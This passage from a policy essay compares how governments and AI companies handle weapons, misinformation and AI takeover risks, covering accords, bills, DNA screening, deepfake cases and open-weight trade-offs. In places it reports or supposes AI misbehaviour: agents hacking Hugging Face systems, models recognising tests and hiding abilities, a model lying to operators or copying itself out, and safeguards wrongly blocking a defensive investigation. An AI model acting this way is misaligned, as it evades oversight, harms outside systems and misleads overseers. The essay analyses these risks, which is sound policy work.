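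On 29 September, Trump signed a public, one-page White House accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agrees to four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The controls are to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That clause closely matches what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face two months earlier.

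The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also does not appoint a common auditor or choose a test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass quite different checks and both claim to have kept their word. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

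Several bills in Congress would address these risks. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan is now reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

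### Who would regulate what

The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws shows how American politicians divide the subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. No statute authorizes this effort. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the federal attempts so far as an executive order, a proposed framework and a draft agency statement. The White House's proposed framework of March 2026 would protect free speech, override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI policies.

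As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the same areas that laws like SB 53 cover. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's new version would let states keep laws that are stronger than the federal one. Both versions would probably leave state laws on election deepfakes in place, since those laws bind the people who publish an advertisement, not the model's developer.

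Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants the same division. At a panel in Washington in December 2026, he argued that states should keep authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's online safety, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If Congress adopts this division, states will remain responsible for misinformation even under a strong federal law.

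### Measures against biological weapons alone

The US policy on synthetic DNA applies at the stage where an attacker has to buy something. In 2024 the government made screening a condition of federal research money, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR). Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, and the White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

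Under a new US policy, laboratories with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes the rules. Suppliers must screen orders with NIST-verified software, check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

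The policy does not bind anyone who uses private money. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a later president could revise the policy. Bills in both chambers could cover the whole market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for such a law, as did leading DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. Congress had not passed one by December. The manufacturers' support is more telling than the AI companies', because the duty to screen would fall on the DNA industry. Firms that already screen orders now compete with firms that save money by not doing so.

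Britain has funded biosecurity work instead of writing rules. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced £100 million of public money for an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines and treatments faster. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more, mostly as credits for computing and use of their models. This approach builds resilience and would help against a natural pandemic as much as against an attack.

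The UK's £100 million AI biosecurity lab is part of a larger package of public funding. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* also lists £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, £130 million for cyber defence and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, bringing the total to £415 million. None of the listed items concerns misinformation.

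### Election deepfakes in court

More than 20 US states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two in 2024. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and the other restricted people from distributing it. A man who had published a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down both laws. The judge ruled that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, and that the other violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

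Montana's law is milder, but it has run into the same difficulty. Within 60 days of the start of voting, it forbids sponsoring a campaign advertisement that the sponsor knows, or should know, is a deepfake of a candidate or party, unless the sponsor clearly discloses the use of AI. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters stopped the state from enforcing the law against a political committee and its organiser, Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator. According to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*, she found that the law probably discriminates by viewpoint, meaning it treats speech differently depending on the opinion expressed. Her order protects only the plaintiffs, so the state can still enforce the law against others.

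The case shows how poorly such laws fit the material they are meant to catch. Bartel's committee had planned to mail a picture of a Democratic legislator as a country-and-western pickpocket, and its earlier mailers had shown fellow Republicans waving pride flags. The state's enforcement official testified that the mailers were satire, which the law exempts. The judge still found a credible threat of prosecution because several people had complained, the official had sent a warning letter and the state had not promised to leave the committee alone, according to *Federal Judge Blocks Montana’s AI Campaign Ad Law* (Lutey, 2026). Bartel's lawyer also argued that the disclosure option was meant to make AI more trouble than it was worth for candidates. Courts have generally accepted disclosure rules more readily than bans, so his argument threatens the states' mildest remedy.

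Narrower laws survive legal challenges more easily. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes platforms remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. The law protects an identifiable victim and does not require a judge to decide which political claims are true.

### What the companies track

AI companies can choose whether to include misinformation in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they must have once a model reaches those capabilities. The three leading developers have made different choices.

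OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside CBRN weapons, cyberattack and autonomy, and the company rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in 2024. OpenAI dropped the category when it revised the framework in April 2025, and now tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It handles persuasion through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning, and through investigations like those that caught the China-linked accounts before the midterms. As a result, OpenAI no longer has to add safeguards before a release because of how a model performs on persuasion tests.

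Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction that September. It added a threshold for models that someone could use to manipulate people, systematically changing their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and causing severe harm. The update also gave more attention to models that might resist people's attempts to direct, modify or shut them down. Google DeepMind's framework is therefore the closest to the EU code.

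Anthropic's framework sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that automates AI research. The company deals with influence operations by banning the accounts responsible. Its legislative proposal of June 2026 goes further than the framework. It would require independent testers to examine every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, which Amodei compares with how American regulators certify aircraft. He wants to limit the blocking power to the four risks and to add protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A government that could also block models for spreading falsehoods would have many opportunities for favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

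The frameworks and usage rules do not show how models behave. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did not refuse requests for images based on common election conspiracies, such as officials stuffing ballot boxes, according to The Standard. Google, which makes Gemini, has the strictest framework on manipulation but did no better here. The framework's threshold concerns long persuasive interactions and would not cover a single fake photograph.

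### How far the pattern holds

Weapons and loss of control usually appear together, as they do in the EU code, the state laws, the White House accord and Anthropic's proposal. But the measures with the most money or the clearest penalties, the UK lab and the DNA policy, concern weapons alone. Loss of control is addressed mainly through duties to test, disclose and report.

The United States mostly leaves misinformation to speech and election law, and Europe does so only partly. China regulates AI-generated misinformation directly. It has banned the use of "deep synthesis" tools to make fake news since January 2023 and has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

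Britain is an intermediate case. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept testing for loss of control, though its new name suggested a narrower focus on weapons and crime. Its researchers also helped run the largest experiments on political persuasion. It evidently regards a model's ability to persuade people as a security question, but leaves it to others to judge whether what people post is true.

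### Why misinformation gets separate treatment

Free-speech law explains more of the American pattern than anything else. Few people claim a right to publish instructions for a nerve agent, but the Constitution usually protects false political speech. Differences between countries support this explanation. China, where the state faces no such limit, regulated fake content early, and the EU, which allows more regulation of speech than the United States, covered manipulation in its code.

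American courts have objected to disclosure requirements as well as bans. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate disinformation and hate speech. A law requiring AI developers to publish the results of persuasion tests would differ because the tests concern a capability, not an opinion, but it would probably face the same First Amendment challenge. Legislators therefore have reason to leave persuasion out of laws they want to survive in court. The First Amendment does not restrain companies, however, so it cannot explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion.

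In 2025, OpenAI said it tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Measurability is a poor reason to exclude persuasion, whose effects researchers have measured in tens of thousands of people with fairly consistent results. Loss of control is harder to measure, since models increasingly recognise tests, yet almost every framework includes it. Severity is a stronger reason to exclude persuasion, because OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

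SB 53 sorts the risks in the same way. If faked messages about closed polling stations kept 20,000 people at home and changed who won a state, the harm under SB 53 would be zero, because nobody would have died and the damage would have no dollar value. The experts in the Delphi study, who could count a democratic collapse as a catastrophe, gave misinformation much more weight. A threshold set in deaths and dollars for a single incident also excludes harm that accumulates over many incidents, even if that harm can be measured.

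Party politics explains some federal decisions, above all the deletion in the AI Action Plan. By contrast, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the momentum of DNA screening to a rare combination of national security concern in both parties, an industry that wanted binding rules, and recent biosecurity incidents. There is also an international consensus against biological weapons. CSIS noted that every country at the Bletchley summit belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, while China, one of the guests, was itself suspected of using AI for disinformation.

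But the parties do not divide neatly over deepfakes. Republican-led Montana passed a law against them, and the dispute there began with mailers in which Republicans attacked other Republicans. The coming Congress will better test whether partisanship is the main obstacle. If it is, Democrats, who won both chambers in November 2026, should now take up misinformation. The laws Crowell & Moring expect them to press for cover data centres, frontier safety, cybersecurity, workers, civil rights and national security, but not misinformation. However, Lau and colleagues find that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate platforms and elections, so Congress may take up misinformation in hearings before it does so in bills.

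The last explanation is that rules are easier to enforce against a few companies than against the general public. Only a handful of companies train models above SB 53's threshold, and a manageable number of suppliers sell synthetic DNA, whereas anyone can clone a politician's voice in twenty minutes for a dollar. The obvious alternative is to regulate the platforms that distribute the recordings, but Section 230 largely prevents this in the United States, as California found. States therefore pursue the sponsors of advertisements, who can be identified, and their laws would do little about anonymous accounts.

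This explanation applies less to chatbots. When a chatbot gives a voter the wrong polling date, the same few developers that already report to California are responsible, and they can test for such errors before release. It would be clear whom a rule should cover, and compliance would be easy to check if the rule covered only voting dates, places and registration rules. States already prohibit some false statements about how to vote, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they may. None of the frontier laws described here includes such a rule for chatbots.

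## Do measures against one risk help or hinder the others?

Several measures against weapons proliferation also reduce the risk of takeover, but few of them do much about misinformation. The measures conflict most over access to strong models. Restricting access makes weapons harder to get and AI systems easier to supervise, but it leaves power with a few companies and governments. Wide access spreads that power but also gives more people dangerous abilities.

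| Measure | Weapons | Misinformation | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Helps | Helps only if testers measure persuasion | Helps, unless the model recognises the test |
| Incident reporting | Helps | Little effect | Helps |
| Protecting model weights | Helps | Little effect | Helps |
| DNA screening | Helps | No effect | Slight help |
| Content labels | No effect | Some help | No effect |
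| Alignment research | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |
| Publishing a strong model's weights | Arms attackers and defenders | Little effect | Disputed |
| Slowing frontier development | Some help | Little effect | Helps |
| Controls on content | Some help | Helps | Could hinder, by strengthening a would-be dictator |

### Measures for several risks, and for one

Outside testing helps against both weapons proliferation and AI takeover because the dangerous skills overlap, especially in hacking. Protecting model weights also helps against both. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's monitoring, and a misaligned system that tried to copy itself elsewhere would have to get past the same security. Incident reports can cover both an agent that escapes from a test and a customer who wants help with a pathogen.

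Amodei's proposed legislation contains all three measures. Developers would have to submit to independent tests, protect their weights, regularly try to break through their own defences, and promptly report incidents in the four areas the tests cover. Misinformation is not one of those areas. The campaigner with the false message about polling stations does not need stolen weights, and nobody would report the message as a safety incident.

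People who doubt that a takeover is likely still want some of these measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency, early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection because they think these measures help whatever AI turns out to be. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they complain that Washington had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both sides of the takeover debate support.

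Other measures are narrower. A supplier that screens DNA orders can stop suspicious ones whether a person or an AI system placed them, so screening would hinder a takeover that relied on a pathogen, but no other kind. Content labels tell viewers that software made an image, if its maker cooperates. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intended. It also helps somewhat against misuse, since developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. But a model that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a terrorist who has removed its safeguards.

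### Restricting access

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give the fullest case for the non-proliferation approach. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a technology should spread widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

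AI may favour attackers in biology and in attacks on critical infrastructure. A virus copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment. Power and water companies may leave known software flaws unfixed for years, because they cannot stop their systems to install a fix or because the software's maker has gone out of business.

They want controls on three things:

- **Chips.** Governments would track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, through licences and inspections. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and stop working if someone smuggled them abroad.
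- **Weights.** Developers would guard these against hackers and against employees who might leak them.
- **Public access.** Companies would filter requests and check the identity of customers who need advanced biology features. The law would presume that a company was partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want developers to protect model weights from well-funded terrorists. They don't ask for protection from a rival superpower's best spies, since that could take years and would drive away many foreign researchers. They consider theft by a superpower less dangerous than publishing the weights, because a superpower has much to lose from using a biological weapon and a terrorist may not. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

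They also admit that non-proliferation is not a permanent solution. Its purpose is to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

### Building defences

The resilience approach starts from the expectation that restrictions will fail. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, point out that training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. So limits on who can build such a model would eventually have to apply to small firms and even individuals.

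"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes harm from AI as a chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Non-proliferation acts on the first two links. Adaptation acts on the rest by making dangerous use harder or riskier, stopping it from succeeding, and limiting the damage when it succeeds.

A law against interfering with elections, backed by credible punishment, might deter the campaigner from sending the message. If the message went out anyway, officials could quickly tell voters that the polls were open. If thousands still stayed at home, a court could order a new vote, which Bernardi and colleagues suggest for extreme cases. None of these steps depends on which model wrote the message. The same framework covers a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers and attacks on infrastructure,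 where spare capacity and rapid repair plans limit the damage.

Bernardi and colleagues regard adaptation as a complement to restrictions, much like preparing for climate change while also cutting emissions. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and want governments to reject non-proliferation, with limited exceptions, because they argue it creates single points of failure. If most products rely on a handful of models, a flaw in one model can expose every product built on it, much as worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the main defence is secrecy, one leak can defeat it. Only researchers at the few companies that control the models would have the deep access that safety research needs.

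They think the world already needed the defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, such as limits on who can buy dangerous materials. In cybersecurity, they point to programs that find software flaws automatically. Although these programs have long outperformed unaided people and been free to download, they became standard tools for defenders.

"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges a trade-off in some of its proposals. Competition between developers, open releases and several overlapping regulators would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology. If it is not, the same policies could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

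### Is a few months enough?

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restricting models would gain a few months at most, since open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely. For a longer delay, they argue, governments would have to license models, restrict ordinary paid access, and perhaps control where researchers may work. Each new generation of models would bring demands for more restrictions. Nuclear non-proliferation required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though it could concentrate on enriched uranium, and they see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. They also note that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

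Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced chips are a bottleneck for AI. They report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. This supports using chip controls to limit who can train the strongest models, but it is much weaker support for using them to limit who can run those models once they are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, but thinks export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints.

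Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the case for resilience by arguing that better defences in biology may not arrive in time. The new US policy on DNA screening supports their argument, since it appeared 18 months after the president ordered it, long after a head start of four to seven months would have ended. The same head start is more useful for software, because repairs can be much quicker.

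This timing can support either side. It could mean that restrictions in biology have to last for years, or that governments should have started on defences much earlier because restrictions never last that long. Both sides want DNA screening and better-protected hospitals and power grids. They disagree about whether to limit who has strong models while these defences are being built.

Sceptics of resilience also doubt that society will have decades to adapt. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from researchers worried about takeover, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this for misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a new tool. Their argument about misuse depends on defenders gaining as much from AI as attackers do.

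The resilience approach depends on competent government, and this is its weakest point. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the federal government is poor at passing laws, funding long projects and coordinating agencies, and that this makes restricting a few companies look attractive. A plan that needs hundreds of hospitals, utilities and local authorities to act can fail in many places without anyone noticing until an attack.

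The Federation of American Scientists recommends combining the approaches by delaying broad access to abilities that favour attackers, giving defenders better tools, and building resilience without using it to excuse risks that developers could have prevented. That order is sensible for the first few months after a new capability appears, but it leaves open what to do when the delay ends.

### Publishing a model that knows virology

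Suppose a company must decide whether to publish the weights of a model that solves laboratory problems in virology better than most specialists.

Publishing the model's weights would help defenders. Vaccine researchers could use the model without a filter blocking legitimate questions, and laboratories could run it without sending confidential data to anyone. In cybersecurity, Hugging Face has already used open-weight models to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on advanced Claude models mistook the investigation for an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in a July 2026 letter not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Some signatories also have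 a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips needed to run such models.

Independent researchers would also benefit, because they could examine the model's inner workings and retrain it for experiments, which a company seldom allows on a closed model. This could help them understand misalignment, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. One commenter on an essay about open weights found little sign that safety researchers had used the largest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and thought they mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, publishing a small model that knows little biology would provide most of the research benefit.

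The main drawback of releasing a model's weights is that the company could never take the model back. Steph Guerra says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that RAND tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack.

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the essay the commenter was responding to, the writer guesses that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. The writer worries most about takeover and wrote the essay soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Nearly all of the estimated deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and the writer thinks publication would raise the yearly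 chance of something similar by a little over 0.1%. Those two numbers give only a little over 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest of the estimate has to come from worse pandemics or from one attack inspiring others.

The writer still thinks publication would probably do more good than harm. The writer puts the chance of AI takeover at about 30%, and thinks even a small contribution to safety research and public awareness would outweigh the deaths. On average, the writer expects AI takeover and other causes to kill around 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. To offset each year of 100,000 deaths, publication would have to reduce that toll by about one part in 16,000. Superforecasters estimate a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which implies an expected toll of about 30 million. Publication would then have to reduce the toll by about one part in 300.

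Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 16,000, or even tell whether it is positive. Publishing models would also help less careful developers build stronger ones, and a commenter suggested that a dangerous model might hide its abilities in tests and then spread once its developer published it. The calculation therefore shows how much the answer depends on one's fear of takeover, but it does not settle whether to publish. The writer would not campaign for publication, and would oppose it once models could speed up AI research by about half, survive and copy themselves without help, or greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons.

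Whether to release a model's weights matters least for misinformation. Propagandists do not need a model with expert knowledge of virology, and researchers have already trained a small open-weight model to be as persuasive as a much larger closed one. One more open model would add little to the risk, though no company could cut off its users.

Keeping the model closed would leave the power it brings in the hands of a few firms. They would decide which scientists count as legitimate, how much to charge and which requests the model refuses. A few insiders could also use the model to seize power, as in the coup scenarios. Bernardi and colleagues list a wider distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of open release. The case for restriction grows stronger as models become more dangerous, but so does the power that restriction gives to the companies.

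There are options between publishing everything and nothing:

- The company could remove virology from the training data before publishing. The essay's writer guesses that this might halve the risk or cut it to a third, though an attacker could train the knowledge back in.
- It could test the worst case first. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI deliberately trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The result did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold for biology, according to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.
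- It could keep the weights and give vetted biologists and independent safety researchers much deeper access. The writer says that better access for researchers would substantially reduce the benefit of publishing.

For the model in this example, deeper access to closed weights looks best. It gives defenders and researchers much of the benefit of open weights, and the company can still withdraw the model if it was wrong about the danger. It leaves power concentrated in the company unless someone outside can overrule its decisions about access. The argument for keeping the weights closed gets weaker once another developer has published an equally capable model, because attackers would use that one.

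### Slowing the frontier

Proposals to slow AI development include the six-month pause in the 2023 open letter, those of Yudkowsky and Soares, and Senator Sanders's bill. The aim is to give safety research time to catch up with AI systems, which addresses the risk of takeover directly. A slowdown would also delay new AI help for people seeking weapons.

A pause in AI development would do very little about misinformation, because existing software would keep producing cheap fakes. Chatbots might even keep giving wrong answers about the news for longer, if newer models make fewer mistakes.

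A pause could also interfere with non-proliferation if it applied only to the leading companies. Other developers would catch up, and the next dangerous ability might first appear in a model that anyone could download. Defenders would then lose the few months of warning they get when a closed model reaches that ability first.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium for another reason. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a moratorium, such as hacking, and a treaty would be worthless without a way to detect secret work. The researchers fear that officials afraid of falling behind would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI. When Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

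In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect fear of sabotage to slow the race to superintelligence. A state that saw a rival close to building it could corrupt the rival's training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Each side would know this and hold back. The paper's term for this is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

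Threatening to sabotage rival superintelligence projects might delay a takeover, but states would need better cyberweapons to make the threat credible, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend developing them. Those weapons could leak or be stolen. A government could also start a war by attacking an ordinary data centre that it mistook for a superintelligence project. To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest agreed steps of escalation, inspections, and building large data centres far from cities.

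### Controls on content

Restrictions on content also restrict lawful speech, because the same words or images can be harmful or legitimate depending on who uses them and why. American courts have objected to election deepfake laws for this reason, and restrictions meant to stop people from making weapons have had the same problem. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that, as first drafted, would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online, which could have covered a chemistry teacher. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped with a crime.

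Content controls can also make it easier for people to seize power using AI. A government that can scan everyone's posts for forgeries can scan them for dissent, and AI makes both much cheaper. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that heavy-handed censorship may destroy the trust it is supposed to protect.

One proposal is to regulate what AI systems say instead of what people say. AI systems would have a duty not to state anything they know to be false, similar to the laws against perjury and fraud. People need some freedom to lie without going to court, but AI systems don't, and testers can check them for lies far more easily than they can check a person. Such a duty could help with AI takeover as well as misinformation, since it would cover a model that lies to its operators about what it has done.

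The duty would still miss a lot of misinformation, including chatbots' honest mistakes about the news and misleading selections of accurate claims. A propagandist running an open-weight model on a private computer could also train it to lie, and no company could stop them.
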